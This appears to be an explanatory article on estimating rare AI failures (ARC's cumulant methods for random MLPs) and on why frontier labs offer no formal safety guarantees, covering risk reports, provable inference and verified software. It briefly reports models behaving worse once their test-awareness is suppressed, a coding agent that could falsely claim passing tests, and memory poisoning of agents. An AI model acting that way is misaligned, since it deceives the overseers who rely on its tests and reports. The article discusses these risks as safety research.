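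Both approaches did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling did best, but it runs the model on inputs and doesn't meet ARC's standard for mechanistic estimation. Wu and Hilton attribute the activation method's weaker results to a poor independence assumption.

That ranking partly depends on how they scored the methods. Their measure of error becomes infinite if an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer investigating a real rare failure wouldn't know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned zero. The activation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities,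 most of all for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It samples artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the samples survive each stage, nine stages reach a probability of $10^{-9}$. Its estimates were less biased than those of the older activation method but more scattered from token to token. Which method is better depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. The older method scored better on the measure that Wu and Hilton used because it tends to overestimate, and that measure penalizes an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high.

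Neither result is close to a certificate. The new method also treats activation coordinates as independent when it fits their distribution, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to that fit. The activations the method samples may not correspond to any real text. The reference figures are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since an event with probability $10^{-9}$ is expected only about four times in $2^{32}$ runs. Nobody has shown that either activation method works on models with more than four layers.

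### A better result for random networks

ARC has since worked on simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that analysis can beat sampling for MLPs with random weights. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

The method describes the distribution of activations in each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

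The two-neuron network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ shows why the higher orders matter. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution, each neuron's output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so $y$ has a mean of 0.80. Treating the neurons as independent gives $y$ a variance of 0.68, but one neuron is always zero when the other is active. Their covariance is −0.16, and including it twice lowers the variance to the correct 0.36. A normal distribution with this mean and variance would put $y$ below zero 9% of the time, although $y$ is never negative. Third-order cumulants describe the asymmetry of $y$'s distribution, which affects the means in later layers.

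The algorithm works through the network once:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by polynomials and use them to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, return the estimated average.

The highest order the method tracks, $K$, determines its accuracy and how much computation it needs. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 pairs, 2.8 million triples and 175 million groups of four. The best versions store the highest-order cumulants in compressed form, which saves a factor of roughly the network's width, $n$.

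For a fixed number of layers, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that analysis can reduce the squared error, averaged over random weights, to the order of $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, whereas sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most about $1/n$. It does not bound the error for any individual network.

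The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. At that width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

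The advantage was larger for rare events. One test estimated the probability that a neuron in a four-layer network exceeded a threshold, with enough compute for about 5,700 samples. For events with a probability near one in 570,000, the typical error of sampling would be about ten times the true probability, which is worse than always guessing zero. The new method's error was under 30%.

### What training changes

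The method works on random networks because their activations stay close to a normal distribution, so low-order cumulants describe most of their behaviour. Training can make specific high-order relations important. Suppose two fair random bits are independent and a third is their XOR. Every pair of the three bits is independent, so an estimator that tracks only pairs estimates a 1/8 chance that all three are 1. This never happens, because the XOR of 1 and 1 is 0. Tracking every group of three would fix this example, but a trained network could depend on relations among dozens of neurons.

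The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which relations to track, and to update it at every training step. Random networks would then be the base case of something like a proof by induction. In 2025 Neyman and colleagues reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. But ARC researcher Mike Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the team doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

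The estimator may also need to follow training from the start. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, studying the finished model would not be enough.

A wrong explanation in a compact proof can only lower the proved accuracy, but wrong advice could make an estimate wrong, because Neyman and colleagues don't require their estimator to check the advice it receives. They argue that a successful method would come with a guarantee of accuracy on average over the randomness of training. No such guarantee exists for trained transformers, so an estimate of one failure in a trillion puts no limit on the true rate. Developers could check estimates of common failures by sampling, but not estimates of the rare failures that motivate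 this research. Training a model to lower the estimate could also reward weights that exploit the estimator's mistakes.

Even random networks remain difficult to analyse when they are deep. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that existing methods break down as depth grows, and that trained networks are challenging "even for tiny models". In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers. Paul Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director to advance the programme, calls it an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*.

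## Why frontier labs have not offered such guarantees

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support their safety claims with test results and written arguments. Outside researchers have proved some narrow facts about released models. For example, Wadhwa and colleagues computed limits on what Llama-3.3-70B will write in response to a given prompt. But a developer has to defend a much broader claim, that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe whatever its users do with it.

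### What the labs publish

With each major model, the labs release a system card or model card, which describes the tests they ran and the results. In typical tests, testers try to get the model to help with weapons or hacking, or put it in a simulated situation where it could deceive its users.

Some of these documents also use interpretability, mostly as another kind of test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing internal representations linked to the model's awareness that it might be in a test. In some settings the model then behaved worse. This is evidence that good test results may partly reflect that awareness, but the experiment, like any ablation, covers only the inputs tried.

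Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue from such evidence to an overall level of risk. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". A commentary, *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, welcomed it as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power have long relied on safety cases.

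According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Evidence of this kind leaves room for judgement, so careful readers can reach different ratings.

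METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) drew on the system card, outside research, METR's own estimate of how long a software task the model can complete, and unpublished material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

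Anthropic has also built a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A customer could use it to check that a provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, and an evaluator could check that the model on sale is the one it tested. The team tried it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

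FlashProve establishes which model wrote a reply and nothing about whether the reply is safe. A harmful answer would get an equally valid proof.

### Model size

FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters because it covers only one computation on one input. Verifiers that cover every input in a region have had credible success only on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. We can safely infer that this limit explains why labs have not offered such guarantees, since no tool could produce a robustness proof for a lab's main model.

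Even with a perfect verifier that could check any model against any specification within a minute, a lab would still need to decide what to prove.

### The missing specification

To prove that a model never helps anyone make a nerve agent, a lab would have to specify the inputs and a condition on the output. The inputs are easy to define, for example as all prompts up to the maximum length. The condition is much harder, because it has to be a program that determines whether a response is acceptable. A list of forbidden words would reject a chemistry textbook and accept instructions written in a simple code. A classifier would do better, but the proof would only show that the classifier accepts every response the model gives, and it could accept harmful ones by mistake.

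The word "never" causes a further problem. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling a language model can produce any text at all, including the worst. A perfect verifier would therefore refute the requirement immediately, for every model. A usable specification needs a limit on probability, such as

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \; P(\text{unacceptable response} \mid x) \le 10^{-9}.$$

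Before anyone can prove that a model never gives dangerous instructions, someone has to define what counts as a violation, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases. For example, they may disagree about whether translating dangerous instructions already in the prompt is a violation, and whether the answer changes if the user is a content moderator.

Deception is even harder to specify, because it depends on more than the output. If a coding agent reports that "all tests passed", the statement may be true, mistaken or a lie. To distinguish a mistake from a lie, the specification would have to identify in the model's activations what it had concluded about the tests, which requires an explanation of the model's internals. The circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues can establish that certain components suffice for an output, but not that an activation represents a belief.

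Wadhwa and colleagues make the point about harmfulness in their work on open-weight models. Applying it to the labs' own decisions is again an inference, but this point is probably the most important reason labs have not offered guarantees, because more computing power would not remove the problem it describes.

Some harms also can't be identified from a single response. An explanation of how a common lock works is equally useful to a locksmith and a burglar. A user can split a dangerous project into twenty harmless-looking questions and ask them from different accounts. A specification that covers these cases has to describe people and the physical world as well as text.

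### Change, commercial pressure and the law

A proof about a model's weights applies only to those weights. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the situation up to July 15, and the company introduced Claude Opus 5 on July 24. A proof completed on July 15 would not have covered the model introduced nine days later. Rerunning a verifier on new weights is easy if its method is general, as it was for the small models of Gross and colleagues. But when new training changes how a model works, a proof that depends on an explanation may need a new explanation.

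A model's inputs can change even if its weights are fixed. An agent reads web pages, files and tool results, and a developer can rewrite its system prompt at any time. A specification written for one prompt and set of tools may not apply after either changes. A specification that covers every possible input avoids this problem but is the hardest to prove.

Proofs also cost money and reduce performance. Certified training makes image classifiers less accurate, and FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally. A lab that accepted these drawbacks when its competitors did not would lose ground to them. Still, commercial pressure probably explains less than it seems to, since no lab could currently prove broad safety however much it spent. It may better explain why labs don't pursue narrower guarantees, such as a filter proved to work even when a short string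 is added to the prompt.

The law doesn't require frontier labs to offer formal guarantees. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The accompanying code of practice calls for a safety framework and a report on each model. A developer can meet all these requirements with tests and written arguments.

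### Short specifications and very long proofs

The same companies have recently produced very large proofs about ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which describes using Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote the paper, had previously worked on compact proofs for transformers.

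The specifications were nearly ready-made because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned each test into a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the number of proved statements at 239.

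The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000. Nobody has to read them, because the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reports in *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* that the work also uncovered bugs that tests had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so random testing would be very unlikely to find it.

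Anthropic warns that verified software can still have bugs, because each guarantee holds only for the stated properties and inputs, under the stated assumptions. The proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a model of Linux. They also don't show that a library gives right answers, so an image decoder that never crashes could still produce the wrong picture.

Google DeepMind took on a more complicated specification. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging protocol, down to the machine code. One of these, forward secrecy, means someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote the proofs, and people worked with AI models on the specifications. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed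 every specification and that the process took four weeks.

As a check, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. Without this check, the team might not have noticed if the specification was too weak to exclude real attacks.

The proofs cover one-to-one messages. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks (which exploit clues such as timing) among the things they leave out. The proofs also take the lowest-level cryptographic components as given, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains.

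In each of these projects, the part people must trust is far smaller than the proof. The table also includes Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of it in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

| Result | What people have to check | Length of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One sentence | 13 million lines |
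| Signal's core library | 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description | 6.5 million lines |
| 123 open-source libraries | 239 no-crash statements and a model of the machine | 180 million lines |

Language models are suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a model invents nonsense, the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again.

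No proof checker can verify that a specification captures what people wanted. Cade Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to define how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it behaves that way. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind objects to letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which would be like a student setting their own exam. His view that people must stay involved concerns software, not model weights.

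An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much stated rules help a model find flaws. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break a program's implicit rules without crashing it. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old code containing 21 known bugs and, in one method, asked it to look for flaws by writing informal correctness proofs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), this method found 8 bugs when the model had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. Some of the difference arose because supplying the broken rule also tells the model roughly where to look. Nobody could supply an equivalent set of rules for a chatbot's behaviour.

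Some software needs only a very short specification. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, gives the example of zlib, a compression library that an AI system translated into Lean and proved correct. For any data under one gigabyte and any compression level,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(\text{data})) = \text{data}.$$

In *Who Watches the Watchers*, the blogger kirancodes ran a verified version of zlib on many generated inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that executes Lean programs. The error did not affect the theorem about zlib, which did not cover the runtime.

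### Whether cheap proofs could help with weights

A proof about software can cover a vast number of inputs because the program has a structure that someone designed. Suppose a loop copies $n$ bytes into a buffer with room for $n$ bytes, using a counter $i$ that starts at 0. To prove that it never writes outside the buffer, it is enough to check that

$$0 \le i \le n$$

holds at the start, and that each pass through the loop preserves it and writes only when $i < n$. These checks cover a file of ten bytes and one of 60 million. The programmer had this rule in mind when writing the loop, even without writing it down.

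Training doesn't leave such rules in a network's weights in readable form. A researcher has to discover a pattern that serves the same purpose, then bound the effect of everything the pattern leaves out. Gross and colleagues did both for models that find the largest number in a list, and most of the difficulty came from the second step.

AI systems could help search for patterns by proposing thousands of explanations for part of a model and keeping those that give a useful bound. The length of the proof would matter less than it used to, now that proofs of over 100 million lines are practical.

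But making proofs easier to write doesn't make bounds tight where a network's small errors cancel for no simple reason. It also doesn't solve the specification problem, because a system that writes excellent proofs still needs a definition of "deceptive".

A more immediate use of formal verification is to check the software around a model. *PerMIT* (2026) protects the long-term memory of AI agents, which an attacker could otherwise fill with misleading content. Its Lean proofs hold for any agent strategy, so they need no assumption about what the weights compute. They apply only to a single user, so they do not cover the multi-user federated protocol. The same approach could be used to verify the code that decides which files an agent may delete or which payments need a person's approval. It would also be worth applying to neural-network verifiers, whose bugs have produced wrong verdicts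 in competition.

Even FlashProve, which comes from a lab that specialises in such work, is only partly verified. The team proved properties of the protocol in Lean but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The prover itself has not been formally verified.

Another possibility is to replace part of a network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a system that studies a network trained to add numbers and writes a Python program that does the same thing. A proof in a verification language then shows that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including ones far longer than those in the training data. The proof covers only the Python program, so users get the guarantee only if they run that program in place of the network. This approach is attractive for tasks with a clean algorithm, such as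 addition, but nobody knows whether most of what a language model does could be rewritten this way.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger role. In 2023 Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader approach called "guaranteed safe AI", and ARIA, a British research funding agency, started the Safeguarded AI programme to develop it.

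"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may take the form of an upper limit on the probability of harm.

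The approach doesn't necessarily require a proof about the weights. For example, if an AI system proposed schedules for a power grid, a separate program could check each schedule against a model of the grid and reject any that might overload a line. The guarantee would concern the schedule, so the AI system could be completely opaque.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters:

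$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model right}) + P(\text{model wrong}).$$

If a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million under its model of the world, but there is a 1% chance that this model leaves out something important, the overall limit is still about 1%. Power grid engineers can use decades of measurements to reduce the chance of such an omission, but nobody knows how to estimate it for a system that advises millions of people on anything they ask.

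Andrew Dickson focuses on this weakness in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Engineers have known these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

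*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar objection about biology. It argues that proving a new molecule or organism harmless would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of human RNA does. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of generally capable systems, and says a company that sold only verified tools would be uncompetitive. These are one researcher's views, not a lab's stated policy.

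Supporters accept many of Dickson's points, including that the slow uptake of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. They reply that the past is a poor guide because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and the world will soon face much more powerful adversaries. The software proofs of late 2026 support the claim about mathematics. They do little to answer Dickson's main objection, that the world is hard to describe, because both projects dealt with programs whose behaviour can be specified exactly.

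In the same talk, Tegmark also proposes banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. The comparison supports proofs less than it may appear to, because drug regulators rely on statistical evidence from clinical trials on a sample of patients and don't require mathematical proof that a drug is safe. An AI law modelled on drug regulation could accept a statistical certificate, provided that the tested prompts resembled real use.

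For now, part of this movement is also working on conventional software. The 2026 slides of Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation describe Signal Shot, a staged effort to verify Signal's protocols and code. The advocates and the speaker at FAR.AI both favour verified software, but they disagree about how much of the safety problem it can solve.
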